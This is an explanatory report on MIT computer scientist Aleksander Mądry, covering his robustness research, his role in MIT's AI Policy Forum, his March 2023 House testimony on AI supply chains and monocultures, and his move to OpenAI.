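# Aleksander Mądry's testimony to Congress and his work in MIT's AI Policy Forum

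## Who is Aleksander Mądry, and how did he come to testify?

Aleksander Mądry is a Polish-born computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), known for studying how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail. From late 2020 he helped lead MIT's AI Policy Forum, which aimed to turn general principles about AI into guidance that governments and companies could use. On 8 March 2023 he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. His most distinctive warning was that companies were starting to build AI products on top of one another, with a few very large models at the bottom. By mid-June he was on leave from MIT and working at OpenAI, the company behind the best known of those models, and that autumn he took charge of its work on catastrophic risks.

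### From algorithms to unreliable AI

Mądry came to AI fairly late. According to the MIT News profile *Doing machine learning the right way*, he enrolled in computer science at the University of Wrocław hoping to program video games, but came to love the theory of algorithms instead, the mathematical study of how to solve computational problems efficiently. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 2011 with a thesis on algorithms for graphs, the mathematical term for networks. He then spent a year at Microsoft Research and three at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He turned to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, only after returning to MIT in 2015. The technique seemed to work, he recalled, "but no one actually understood how and why."

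By March 2023, Mądry held three posts relevant to the hearing. The House Oversight Committee's short biography, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), lists him as Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing, director of the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-lead of the AI Policy Forum. According to MIT CSAIL's *Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML)*, the center aims to create AI systems that are robust, reliable and safe enough for use in the real world.

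In an article about Mądry, Martineau (2018) explained the engineering term "robust" as meaning reliable in most situations and able to withstand outside interference. An AI system's robustness is how well it keeps working when its inputs are unfamiliar or someone has tampered with them.

These systems have trouble with unfamiliar inputs because of how they learn. Training an image classifier, for instance, means adjusting it until its answers match the labels on thousands of pictures. The classifier will use any pattern in those pictures that helps, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use "distribution shift". Congressman Gerald Connolly gave a good example at the March hearing, without using the term. In the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), he describes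 a system that learns about pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from hundreds or thousands of images. If all the images come from one homogeneous group of people, the system may do very well on further images from that group and badly on everybody else's, and a test that uses only the original group will not reveal the problem.

Nobody in Connolly's example means any harm, but people can also manipulate an input deliberately to make a system fail. Image classifiers are easy to fool this way. A change too slight for a person to notice, sometimes to the colour of a single pixel, can change the answer. Researchers call such an input an "adversarial example". Mądry's group found a possible explanation, which is that a classifier that tells cats from dogs may rely on features of the image that people do not use. Altering only those features can make the model consistently mistake cats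 for dogs, while a person still sees a cat. Mądry told MIT News that such models "didn't actually solve the classification problem we intend them to solve."

Research on robustness raises policy questions. A hospital buying a system for reading scans, or an agency deciding whether to approve one, will usually see an accuracy figure. The research shows that this figure may be a poor guide to how the system will perform at another hospital or against a malicious user. Someone has to decide how much evidence of reliability to require, who must provide it, and which uses should wait until it exists. Engineers can inform those decisions but have no authority to make them. Mądry had taken part in discussions of AI law for some years before he testified, and in autumn 2022 he taught an MIT course called "AI, Decision Making, and Society", according to his web page.

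The federal government was already funding much of this research. Witnesses who do not work for the government must disclose public money connected with a hearing's subject, and Mądry's *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (House Oversight Committee, 2023) lists five federal grants from the previous three years, worth about $4.9 million in total. The largest, almost $3.7 million, came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, for a project on "guaranteed robust" AI. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the National Science Foundation supplied the rest. A further $775,000 came from Singapore, for work on how robust models are under real-world conditions. Mądry, who signed the form on 4 March, answered "N/A" to the question of whether he was a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject.

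Mądry's best-known results on AI concerned image classifiers, while most of the excitement in Congress that spring was about chatbots. In the *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), which he filed with the subcommittee in March, he argued that the newest language models had the same two weaknesses.

### What was new in early 2023

ChatGPT, an OpenAI chatbot that people could use by typing requests in plain English, was a little over three months old when the subcommittee met. Another witness, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reminded the members that it had reached a million users in five days.

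Mądry explained to the subcommittee that ChatGPT works on a simple principle. Given a passage of text, the model produces a word that is likely to come next. After "Once upon a time, in a land far far", it would produce "away". (This is a simplification, since OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's judgements of its answers.) Size set the new systems apart. A model's parameters, which Mądry compared to knobs, are numbers that training adjusts to fit the data. He said a system like ChatGPT had hundreds of billions of parameters and was trained on at least 160 times the text of Wikipedia. There was no official figure for the cost, but he cited estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and run it.

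Few organisations can spend that much, and those that do have a strong incentive to sell the result to others. GPT, the model underneath ChatGPT, is what Mądry called a base model, a large, expensive, general-purpose model on which other companies build their own products. Many researchers say "foundation model" instead. A firm that wants software to summarise job interviews can use GPT instead of training its own language model. It can send the text of each interview to GPT over the internet through an application programming interface (API), pay a fee for each request, and show the answer to its customers under its own brand.

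OpenAI had been selling access to earlier models in this way for some time, and Mądry counted more than 900 organisations that already used its base models in their business. Household names were now joining them. Coca-Cola, Spotify and Snap all announced plans to build on OpenAI's systems within a single week in February 2023. On 1 March, one week before the hearing, OpenAI made the model behind ChatGPT available through its API. The company's announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, listed Snap and Quizlet among the first customers. Snap, whose Snapchat app had 750 million monthly users, was offering Snapchat+ subscribers a chatbot called My AI. Quizlet, a study tool, had more than 60 million student users.

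Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's customers could pay for dedicated computing capacity, but otherwise their requests ran on servers shared with other customers. Companies with nothing else in common now relied on the same model, and often on the same machines, which bears on Mądry's later argument.

### The hearing of 8 March 2023

The hearing, "Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution?", opened at 2:19 on a Wednesday afternoon in the Rayburn House Office Building, before the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation. The subcommittee was a new panel of the House Oversight Committee, as Friedman (2023) noted in *The Week Ahead*, and its first hearing was on AI. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired it. Connolly, a Democrat from Virginia, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The two had previously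 worked together on a law to protect federal computers against future quantum machines, and they were friendly to each other throughout the opening.

Mace opened the hearing with several minutes of sensible generalities, saying that AI should be ethical and transparent and that Congress should create a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable for what their systems do. She then revealed that ChatGPT had written every word up to that point. A colleague, Jake Auchincloss, had already delivered an AI-written statement on the House floor, but Mace believed hers was the first to open a hearing.

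Four witnesses followed. Schmidt now chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit he had founded to work on AI and other emerging technologies, and he spent much of his time on the need to stay ahead of China. Mądry spoke second. Scott Crowder, a vice president at IBM, talked mostly about quantum computing and asked for more federal investment in it. Merve Hickok led research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which compares the AI policies of 75 countries. She answered the question in the hearing's title with a plain no, saying the country lacked the laws, the public education and the expertise in government. The committee's web page for the hearing, also called *Advances in AI* (2023), lists Hickok as the minority witness, meaning the Democrats chose her.

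Mądry was the panel's specialist in how machine-learning models behave, but Mace said the members also looked forward to hearing from him about policy challenges and moral and ethical questions. In her opening remarks, according to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*, she cited *The Age of AI*, a book that Schmidt had written with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher. Huttenlocher was dean of the MIT college that had set up the AI Policy Forum, and Mądry thanks him for his help in his written statement. He also thanks Asu Ozdaglar and Luis Videgaray, whom MIT News' *Q&A* names as his fellow co-chairs of the forum.

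The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, led by Gary Peters and Rand Paul, had held its own AI hearing at ten that morning. Mace acknowledged that the Senate "beat us by four hours." One of the Senate witnesses was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist from Brown University who mentions in his *Remarks* (2023) that he helped draft the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

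### What counts as his testimony

House rules require witnesses, as far as practicable, to submit a written statement in advance and to limit their opening remarks to a brief summary of it. The committee publishes the statement a day before the witness appears, if it can. Mądry's statement is fourteen pages long, including references.

The witnesses testified under oath, and Mace gave each of them five minutes. Mądry's oral statement is therefore much shorter than his written one and makes three points instead of four. Some of his argument appears only in the written statement, including his claim that AI systems can change one another's behaviour in unpredictable ways when a developer connects them.

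Members then questioned the witnesses aloud, also in five-minute turns. These exchanges are useful for learning what a witness will say without preparation, but less useful for finding careful definitions. After a hearing, members may send "questions for the record", which the witness answers in writing. Mace and Connolly each sent Mądry a set.

### From the forum to OpenAI

The main dates run as follows.

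- 19 October 2020: MIT's provost and Huttenlocher announce the AI Policy Forum in an email to the university, as the student newspaper reported in The Tech's *Schwarzman College of Computing launches AI Policy Forum* (2020).
- 6–7 May 2021: the forum holds its first symposium, on AI in finance, mobility and healthcare, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT AI Policy Forum*.
- 19 May 2022: a second symposium brings together people from government, business and universities.
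- 28 September 2022: the forum holds a day-long summit, its third and last event.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 1 March 2023: OpenAI lets other companies build on the model behind ChatGPT.
- 8 March 2023: Mądry testifies to the House subcommittee.
- 13 June 2023: Mądry testifies to a Senate subcommittee on human rights. A footnote to his June *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) discloses that he has recently begun a leave from MIT, which he is spending at OpenAI, and that he speaks only for himself.
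- October 2023: OpenAI announces a team called Preparedness, with Mądry at its head, to track and guard against catastrophic risks from its models, in *Frontier risk and preparedness*.
- 6 December 2023: Mądry addresses a Senate forum on AI, this time for the company, in the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023).
- July 2024: OpenAI moves him from Preparedness to research on AI reasoning, as The Information reported.

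## What was MIT's AI Policy Forum, and what did Mądry do there?

When MIT launched the AI Policy Forum in autumn 2020, universities, campaign groups and international bodies had already published dozens of documents in favour of fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability in AI, but these principles were hard to apply.

Lending is a good example, which Luis Videgaray, a co-chair of the forum, gave to MIT News in September 2022. In the United States and many other countries, a lender that turns somebody down must explain why. Banks increasingly rely on machine-learning models for these decisions, and may struggle to work out how a model reached a particular answer. A regulator could forbid such models or accept a looser kind of explanation. The principle that AI should be transparent doesn't settle which to choose, because the regulator also has to consider the people who might get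 credit only if lenders can use the new models.

The forum's founders wanted to help with decisions like this. In the forum's launch announcement, Dan Huttenlocher, dean of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, promised guidance for particular uses of AI rather than "another set of principles around AI."

Under the plan, MIT researchers would chair task forces of technical and policy experts, and each task force would hold workshops over several months. Their findings would feed into an "AI Policy Framework", a tool that governments could use to measure their progress and choose practices to suit their priorities. The forum would discuss its work so far at a public meeting in May 2021 and complete the yearlong process with a larger event that autumn. The organisers would judge the forum by whether it had "translated principled agreement into actionable outcomes" and brought scientists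 and policymakers closer together.

Huttenlocher chaired the forum and still had that title at its last event. By May 2022 MIT was also calling Mądry, Videgaray and Asu Ozdaglar the forum's co-leaders, and by September its co-chairs. Ozdaglar headed MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Videgaray, an economist, had been Mexico's finance minister and then its foreign minister. According to MIT AI Policy Forum's *Steering Committee & Leadership Group*, the steering committee had members from the OECD, the World Bank, Google and several other universities. It also included the chief executive of the foundation of Stephen Schwarzman, the financier whose $350 million gift had helped create the college.

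Ozdaglar told MIT News that the forum worked "behind the scenes" with small groups on specific questions, then used larger gatherings to draw attention to possible solutions. Working in small groups this way is a sensible way to get officials to speak frankly, but it also makes the forum hard to judge, since agendas, interviews and press reports cover the larger gatherings much better.

### Three task forces and three meetings

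The forum started with task forces on finance and mobility and soon added one on health care. Mądry co-chaired the finance group. The forum's *AI Policy for Healthcare* lists Regina Barzilay, an MIT specialist in AI and health, and Daniel Weitzner, a former White House technology official, as co-chairs of the health group, which covered topics from patient privacy to global disease surveillance.

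All three groups presented their work at the first symposium, in May 2021, which MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Forum* advertised as a "preview". Government Technology's *From Principle to Practice* (2021) reported that speakers wanted countries to commit to common ethical principles for AI, much as they had reached agreements on nuclear weapons. This was somewhat at odds with the view of the forum's founders that the world already had enough principles. Videgaray brought the discussion back to trade-offs, where he said the real policy questions begin.

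The autumn event did not take place that year. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's list of the forum's events has nothing between May 2021 and the second symposium in May 2022, which had panels on AI laws, auditing, clinical data and autonomous vehicles. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said that regulation seems to have two phases, one when it is too early to tell what to do and one when it is too late to do anything. He thought most people would place AI in the first phase, but that governments might still need to act then because there is no phase in between.

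The best-documented example of the forum's method is a series of sessions on health data, organised by Marzyeh Ghassemi and David Sontag of MIT and Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted to give researchers easier access to medical records without compromising patients' privacy. Each expert presented on one topic and had to propose a concrete policy for it. MIT News' *Exploring emerging topics in artificial intelligence policy* describes several of the recommendations. One was to extend to more holders of data a "safe harbor" like the one in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which lets an organisation share records after removing details that identify the patient. Others were to fund private health institutions to prepare datasets and to remove federal obstacles to research on health data.

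A legislator could act on these proposals. The organisers said a report would follow soon, but the college's page on the forum does not list one.

Mądry gave the closing remarks at that symposium. He said his "dream" was for researchers, companies and policymakers to meet, understand one another's concerns and work out solutions together.

The summit on 28 September 2022 had much more prominent speakers. insideHPC's *MIT AI Policy Forum Virtual Summit Sept. 28 to Explore Challenges* (2022) lists the heads of UNESCO and the OECD among them, along with Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The programme in OODA Loop's *From AI Principles to AI Practice at a Global Scale* shows that Mądry moderated a conversation with Eric Schmidt, who later testified alongside him at the House hearing.

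The programme still listed Mądry as co-chair of the finance task force. In a panel on the task force's subject, an official from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the economist Kevin Hassett and the heads of two companies discussed how to regulate lending decisions that a computer makes or suggests. Jonathan Parker, who led the finance department at MIT's business school, moderated.

The task force's conclusions are much harder to establish. The college's page lists no report from it or from the other two task forces, and does not mention the AI Policy Framework. Mądry's role as co-chair and the 2021 presentation are on record, but no set of finance recommendations is attributed to him.

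### Where the supply-chain argument came from

The argument that Mądry took to Congress left a much clearer trail. It concerned the AI supply chain, the network of organisations, models and datasets that together produce an AI product. (The phrase has nothing to do with using AI to manage warehouses or shipping.)

He set out the main points in an interview that MIT News published on 11 May 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When asked which technical trend mattered most for policy, he said that organisations had begun to outsource the creation of training data and even the training of the models, which put a chain of businesses between the first developer and the consumer. He asked how policymakers should deal with the resulting "fragmentation of responsibility", and with risks that arise at the "seams" where one company's work meets another's.

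He also worried about "mono-cultures", in which many organisations rely on the same AI model. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy one crop grown over a wide area. If every bank in a city bought its credit scores from one supplier, every bank would refuse an applicant whom the supplier's model misjudged, whereas previously one might have said yes. Mądry thought very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's BERT would make all these problems worse.

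Eight days later he discussed the subject at the second symposium, on a panel about auditing AI. The forum's *AI Policy Forum Symposium 2022* gives outsourcing and large "core" models as two reasons auditing was becoming more complicated. Videgaray moderated the panel. The other panellists were an executive from the bank Capital One, the French government's AI coordinator and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards.

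Videgaray applied the argument to finance in his September interview with MIT News. Lenders ranging from large banks to local credit unions were buying tools from financial technology companies to decide who gets a loan. He asked who is accountable for a tool's mistakes when it reaches a lender through several layers of outsourcing, and how regulators could keep protecting fairness and financial stability.

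Gensler made a related point at the summit that week. He said that if many financial technology companies build on one AI provider, that provider becomes "a node that's every bit as systemically relevant as maybe a stock exchange". The Politico report reproduced on the MIT AI Policy Forum's news page quotes him as referring to "open-AI", so it's not quite certain that he meant the company OpenAI. Either way, a failure at a widely used AI provider could spread to the companies that rely on it, just as an outage at a stock exchange stops everyone who trades there.

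Gensler did not think this called for new laws on AI. He preferred to rely on existing rules for investor protection and financial stability, according to Vereckey in *SEC's Gary Gensler on how artificial intelligence is changing finance*. But he warned that a financial crisis in 2027 or 2034 might originate in predictive data analytics.

Nothing on record shows that Gensler got the idea from Mądry, whose interview came out four months earlier. Gensler had taught at MIT's business school before he joined the SEC, and he may well have reached the same view independently.

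The link between the forum's leaders and the House testimony is much firmer, because Mądry had developed his argument with other people. He told the subcommittee that products built from several companies' AI would be harder to audit, and asked who would be liable when something went wrong. He and Videgaray had both raised these issues in 2022. He thanked Videgaray and Ozdaglar in his written statement, and in spring 2023 his collaborators described the testimony as an overview of "our thinking about AI deployment".

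### The newsletter

Thoughts on AI Policy, a newsletter by those collaborators, began a few weeks after the House hearing. Mądry and Videgaray wrote it with Sarah Cen, Aspen Hopkins, Andrew Ilyas and Isabella Struckman.

In their first post, *On AI Deployment*, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) argued that people were disagreeing about two things. One was what AI could do, such as whether ChatGPT could reason or when a car would be able to drive itself anywhere. The other was whether AI would help or harm society, for example by making workers more productive or by putting them out of work permanently. Cen and colleagues thought both subjects important, but they complained that hardly anyone was discussing who puts AI systems into use and how. They thought current trends in deployment would probably make some existing AI policies ineffective.

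The post doesn't mention the forum, and the newsletter seems to have been a separate project involving some of the same people. The newsletter had two main series in 2023.

| Post | Date in 2023 | Did Mądry sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| **On AI Deployment** | | |
| We need to talk about AI deployment | By 3 April | Yes |
| AI supply chains (and why they matter) | 3 April | Yes |
| Who will provide AI to the world? | 1 May | Yes |
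| The Diverse Landscape of AI Supply Chains | 21 May | Yes |
| Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI | 18 June | No |
| Three proposals for regulating AI | 7 August | No |
| **AI Accountability & Transparency** | | |
| Introduction | 5 September | Yes |
| Making Sense of AI Risk Scores | 5 September | Yes |
| Auditing AI: How Much Access Is Needed to Audit an AI System? | 14 September | Yes |

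Cen and Mądry wrote the second series with James Siderius, Cosimo Fabrizio and Martha Minow, a former dean of Harvard Law School who had spoken at the forum's summit. The newsletter also carried Mądry's testimony to both chambers of Congress and some of his answers to members' questions. Cen, Ilyas and Videgaray share the byline with him on the House testimony.

Mądry's name is missing from the deployment series from 18 June, five days after he told a Senate subcommittee that he was on leave at OpenAI. The archive does not explain the gap. A conflict of interest with his job at OpenAI doesn't seem to explain it either, because he signed all three posts in September, including the one on how much access an auditor needs to an AI system, a question that also affected the company. Cen, Hopkins, Struckman and Videgaray wrote "Three proposals for regulating AI", so it isn't a statement of Mądry's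 own position.

He later returned to the subject in a post published under his name and those of Hopkins, Struckman and Videgaray. The post, dated 19 January with no year, distinguishes AI supply chains from AI "value chains".

### Teaching military leaders

Mądry also worked with the armed forces. At the March hearing, Congressman Stephen Lynch asked how the country could train more technical people. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Mądry answered that people learn AI best by applying it to real problems, and that he had discussed the government's shortage of technical people with the Department of Defense.

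Mądry was a faculty director of a three-day MIT course, "Artificial Intelligence for National Security Leaders". The idea came from conversations in 2019 between senior Air Force officers and members of a research programme that the Air Force runs with MIT. Major John Radovan, the programme's deputy director, started work on the course in February 2020. After a pilot, he brought in Mądry and other professors to improve the curriculum. MIT AeroAstro's *Educating national security leaders on artificial intelligence* reports that participants came from every branch of the US military, and some came from other NATO countries.

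Many of these officers had no technical background. For the first day and a half they learned what AI and machine learning are, how the technology depends on data, and how it can go wrong. The lessons included the deliberate manipulation of AI systems, the subject of Mądry's best-known research. The course then turned to management, and the officers considered how they would introduce AI in their own units. Roberto Fernandez, a management professor and the other faculty director, said the aim was to create "smart consumers at the command level".

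That aim is modest but useful, because a commander who has seen how easily someone can fool an image classifier may ask a contractor better questions. More than 30 defence and foreign officials attended a single session in May, according to Chase's *Security leaders learn AI fundamentals through MIT course*. Neither account of the course offers evidence on whether they bought or used AI differently afterwards. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI for National Security Leaders* still advertises the course at $5,900 a person, with no date set, and lists Mądry among the teachers as a visiting professor.

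### What became of the forum

The college now writes about the forum in the past tense, without saying when or why it closed. In November 2026 the forum's old home page displayed a database error above text that still described its work as running in yearlong cycles.

By the organisers' own test, the forum has few visible results. The college's page on the forum does not name a law, regulation or agency decision that came out of its work. Officials may have used what they heard there, and private discussions could easily have influenced somebody without leaving a record. But the evidence MIT has published is not enough to credit the forum with a particular policy.

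Some of the forum's people went on to MIT's next policy project. In November 2023 the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing (2023) published a brief on how the United States should govern AI. *AI Policy Briefs* lists Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and David Goldston as the authors, advised by a committee on AI regulation. Huttenlocher and Ozdaglar had led the forum, and Goldston had given the newsletter's authors comments on their first post. Mądry, by then head of Preparedness at OpenAI, was not an author.

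It's harder to say how many of the forum's ideas they took with them. The brief emphasizes safety in fields the government already regulates, such as health, law and finance, and two of those were subjects of the forum's task forces. But starting from existing regulation is common, and Gensler had recommended something similar for finance, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence.

The work on supply chains has lasted longer than the forum. The newsletter's six original authors turned their argument into an academic paper, *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues), with two case studies of how these chains complicate both the development and the regulation of AI. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) continued the research without Mądry or Videgaray. Cen has moved to Stanford, where her team is building a tool to map which AI companies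 depend on which others. The data come from public sources, including the reports that companies file with the SEC (Cen, *AI Supply Chains*, 2025).

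## What did he tell the House subcommittee in March 2023?

Mądry told the subcommittee that AI was about to spread through the whole economy, that it carried serious risks, and that policymakers were neglecting the way companies build AI products on top of one another. He wanted Congress to begin by asking AI companies what they were building and why, and he wanted the government itself to get much better at using AI. He did not recommend a particular law.

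### The written statement

Mądry organised his written statement around four points. The first was that AI would become deeply integrated into the economy and society, largely because it had become so easy to use. Anyone could ask ChatGPT to draft a memo about a hiring meeting in much the same words they would use with a human assistant. He expected this ease of use, combined with the enormous scale of the new models, to make them more pervasive than any earlier AI tools.

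His second point was that policymakers had to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. He was enthusiastic about the benefits. GitHub Copilot, which writes code from plain-English instructions, was quickly becoming indispensable to programmers, and he thought later tools might suggest promising experiments to scientists or give every student an "infinitely patient tutor".

Mądry sorted the risks into three groups. The first was unreliability, the subject of his own research. The second was bias. AI systems repeat the biases in their training data, which for language models often includes text from Reddit, and the biases of their designers, who may be unaware of them. The third was misuse. Mądry cited cases in which people had used AI to commit fraud, make fake intimate images of former partners and spread disinformation, and he expected more of this as the tools became more convincing.

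Mądry wrote that these risks were "very real" but "also manageable", because researchers had already identified and studied many of them. This is the weakest step in the statement, since researchers can study a problem for years without solving it, and a page earlier he had written that even experts had a very poor understanding of the extent of the reliability problems. He made his claim conditional on "continued effort", and he wanted the highest priority given to mitigating and monitoring the risks, for example through audits. But he did not say who should carry out the audits or what they should check.

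Next, Mądry warned regulators that ChatGPT's humanlike writing could mislead them into thinking of it as a person and assuming that rules written for people would work on it too. He cautioned in particular against relying on a chatbot's own explanation of a decision.

The last point, on the AI supply chain, takes up the most space. In Mądry's terms, base models are "upstream" and the products that developers build on them are "downstream". His diagram shows one base model supplying three specialised models, for summarising text, transcribing speech and extracting key facts. These in turn supply a hiring tool, a podcast app and a personal assistant. Because base models cost so much to build, he expected only a handful of them, with an "almost Cambrian explosion" of start-ups and new uses downstream. (The Cambrian explosion was the relatively sudden appearance of many kinds of animals more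 than 500 million years ago.)

Mądry also gave a new example of the "mono-cultures" he had warned about in 2022. If a flaw in a base model made a hiring tool biased against applicants from one high school, he wrote, every system that used the tool would probably have the same bias, and graduates of that school would struggle to find any job. Financial institutions that used the same language model to help manage assets might all make the same mistake at once, he added, citing a paper by Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey on AI and financial stability. He also asked what would happen to the systems built on a base model if it suddenly went offline.

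Mądry also discussed downstream products that combine several AI components, often from different companies. These composite systems might be even less predictable than a single model, partly because the components can change one another's behaviour. If such a system discriminated against job applicants, it would be unclear which company was to blame. Mądry concluded that any policy that overlooked this complexity seemed "destined for failure". He added that the supply chain was also a matter of national security because it would determine who controls where, when and how people use AI.

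### Cutting it to five minutes

According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Mądry spoke about AI's spread, benefits and risks as a single point, then about human intuition, and finally about the supply chain.

The shorter version was gloomier. He summarized the risks briefly, adding that AI undermines accountability, but left out his assurance that they were manageable and his call for audits. He also warned that relying on tools like ChatGPT without precautions, especially in education, could have "disastrous consequences" for people's ability to reason. He still asked the members to weigh the positives against the negatives and told them that AI's impact was not a foregone conclusion.

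In his spoken remarks, Mądry gave only an outline of the supply-chain argument. He said that anyone who stopped at his first two points would have "a major blindspot", and he kept the sudden outage, the question of liability and the point about power. He left out the high-school example and the technical reasons for his pessimism about layered AI, so someone who only listened would have learned that composite systems are hard to predict, audit and regulate, but not much about why.

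Mace said the members had read the written statements. Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, had evidently read Mądry's, because he later asked about Mądry's "fourth" point, which appears only in the written version.

### Terminators and social media

Ten members asked questions, and Mądry spoke during six of their turns. Mace, who went first, asked him whether AI could really threaten humanity's existence or whether that was "just science fiction". Schmidt had just complained that everyone imagines AI as the killer machines in the *Terminator* films.

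Asked about catastrophic risk, Mądry said the answer depended on what one counts as catastrophic. Like Schmidt, he was "not too worried" about a "Terminator-style scenario", but he feared "something more mundane but essentially very, very corrosive". Social media companies already used AI to decide what people see, in a way he considered neither transparent nor aligned with society's goals. He worried that companies would develop generative models with the same aim of making as much money and winning as many users as possible.

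Mace suggested that AI might put the divisiveness of social media "on steroids". Mądry thought the comparison was justified because he expected ChatGPT to become much more pervasive than social media. He wondered whether children would learn to reason or simply trust ChatGPT's answers.

This answer looks odd in retrospect, because by October Mądry was running OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks. But he was rejecting one particular catastrophe scenario, which Schmidt had brought up a few minutes earlier, and later in the hearing he said he was "really worried" about AI in war. Still, Mace had invited him to talk about the end of humanity, and he chose to talk about social media. He did not mention engineered viruses in any of his answers, although Schmidt did.

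Members of Congress have since become more willing to raise such fears themselves. A subcommittee's roundtable on AI in April 2026 "took a turn toward the existential" as lawmakers voiced their anxieties, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office.

### Questions before rules

Gerald Connolly doubted that the government would do much about any of this, and asked why AI should be any different from social media. Congress had been very reluctant to regulate social media, he said, and had let Silicon Valley entrepreneurs become billionaires while they decided what content to allow and who could use their services.

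Mądry replied that he strongly believed in regulation as a way to align technology with the interests of society. But he was wary of premature rules, and said that even rushed regulation might not be fast enough for AI. The government could start sooner by asking companies what they were doing and why, what objectives they had given their algorithms, and how anyone would know whether the algorithms met them. He said it should also have some say in the objectives, and could not "abdicate AI to the big tech", because those companies, however capable, had different priorities.

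Connolly said he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid regulation. Mądry answered that this was exactly what worried him, so they should have the conversations they could have now.

His approach has a practical advantage, since a committee can question a company within weeks, while a law may take years to pass and may by then govern the wrong technology. But it doesn't really answer Connolly, because a lack of questions hadn't been the problem. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted soon afterwards that Congress had been aggressive in demanding documents and testimony from technology companies but very reluctant to write new rules for social media. Mądry also didn't explain what members should do if they disliked the answers.

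Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked about risks to personal privacy and then, because Mądry had not caught the question, about potential risks in general. Mądry said that AI "works most of the time but not always", and that users may not notice when it fails. He added that systems that take in people's data may come to know them better than they know themselves. He also worried about wars that move too fast for human judgement.

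That last worry came from Schmidt, who had just described to Burchett a future war between North Korea and the United States that begins and ends within a millisecond. Mądry was less concerned about the war itself than about the preparations for it, since people have no good intuition for how to make systems safe when events happen so quickly. His concerns went beyond his written statement, which does not include privacy or automated war among its risks.

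Only Mfume asked Mądry about the supply chain. He asked how it would affect the distribution of power in a world with AI. Mądry first explained how the supply chain works, using a résumé-screening tool as his example, and had said little about power when Mfume moved on to China.

Schmidt soon added a complication in reply to Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican. He said that training a model is very expensive but that anyone who has the finished model can run it on a laptop, and he expected terrorists to take advantage of this. If he was right, a few companies might build all the important models and still have little control over who uses them. This applied only to models that outsiders could obtain, however, and OpenAI did not give its customers a copy of the model behind ChatGPT. Schmidt invited Mądry to help him explain, but the transcript does not record a contribution from Mądry.

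### Expertise inside the government

In one of two exchanges about the government's ability to use AI, Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Schmidt what had become of the recommendations of a national commission on AI that Schmidt had led. Schmidt thought about half had been adopted, but he said the government had made no progress in how it hired and promoted technical people. He wanted a civilian version of the military academies, where students would receive technical training in return for public service.

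Mądry saw the shortage as an opportunity for people to join the Department of Defense or another government programme for three to five years, learn AI on the job, and then take their skills back to the private economy, which also needed them. This would cost less than a new academy, but it depends on the government being able to attract these people and having experienced staff they can learn from.

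Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, asked why a defence establishment that had developed the internet and GPS now struggled to adopt new technology. Schmidt blamed a procurement system built around 15-year cycles, which suits software badly. Mądry agreed that the problem was mostly bureaucracy, although he thought the Pentagon's research arm should do more on generative language models. He said "kind of silly" organisational problems had left the department "completely crippled" in adopting AI, which was why his MIT course for military leaders covered management as well as AI.

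Khanna also asked whether Silicon Valley would lead the world in AI. Mądry said it was doing great, but that the country should not "abdicate" progress on a strategically important technology to it. Schmidt interjected, "Speaking as a professor at MIT." Mądry agreed and added that he liked Silicon Valley.

Mądry had used the same verb with Connolly. Across the two answers, he wanted the government to monitor the AI companies, but also to advance the technology and put it to public uses that those companies had no particular reason to pursue.

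### How the witnesses differed

Schmidt called the competition with China a "national emergency" and thought that American companies, universities and government would get "pretty close to what we want" if Congress supported them and dealt with misuse at the edges. He did have some rules in mind. Schmidt (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, proposed that online platforms establish where their content comes from, know who their users are, and publish the algorithms they use to promote content. (About half of the document is a sample speech that he had ChatGPT write in his voice.)

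Mądry never mentioned China in his written or spoken testimony. He also described the technology differently from Schmidt, who spoke of "nonhuman intelligences" with abilities that their makers had not fully discovered. Mądry called the same systems "a simple computation executed at impressive scale". Both men accepted that experts did not understand why the models behave as they do, so their disagreement was partly one of emphasis. Schmidt wanted to convey how large a change was coming, while Mądry wanted to stop people from trusting a chatbot as they would a person.

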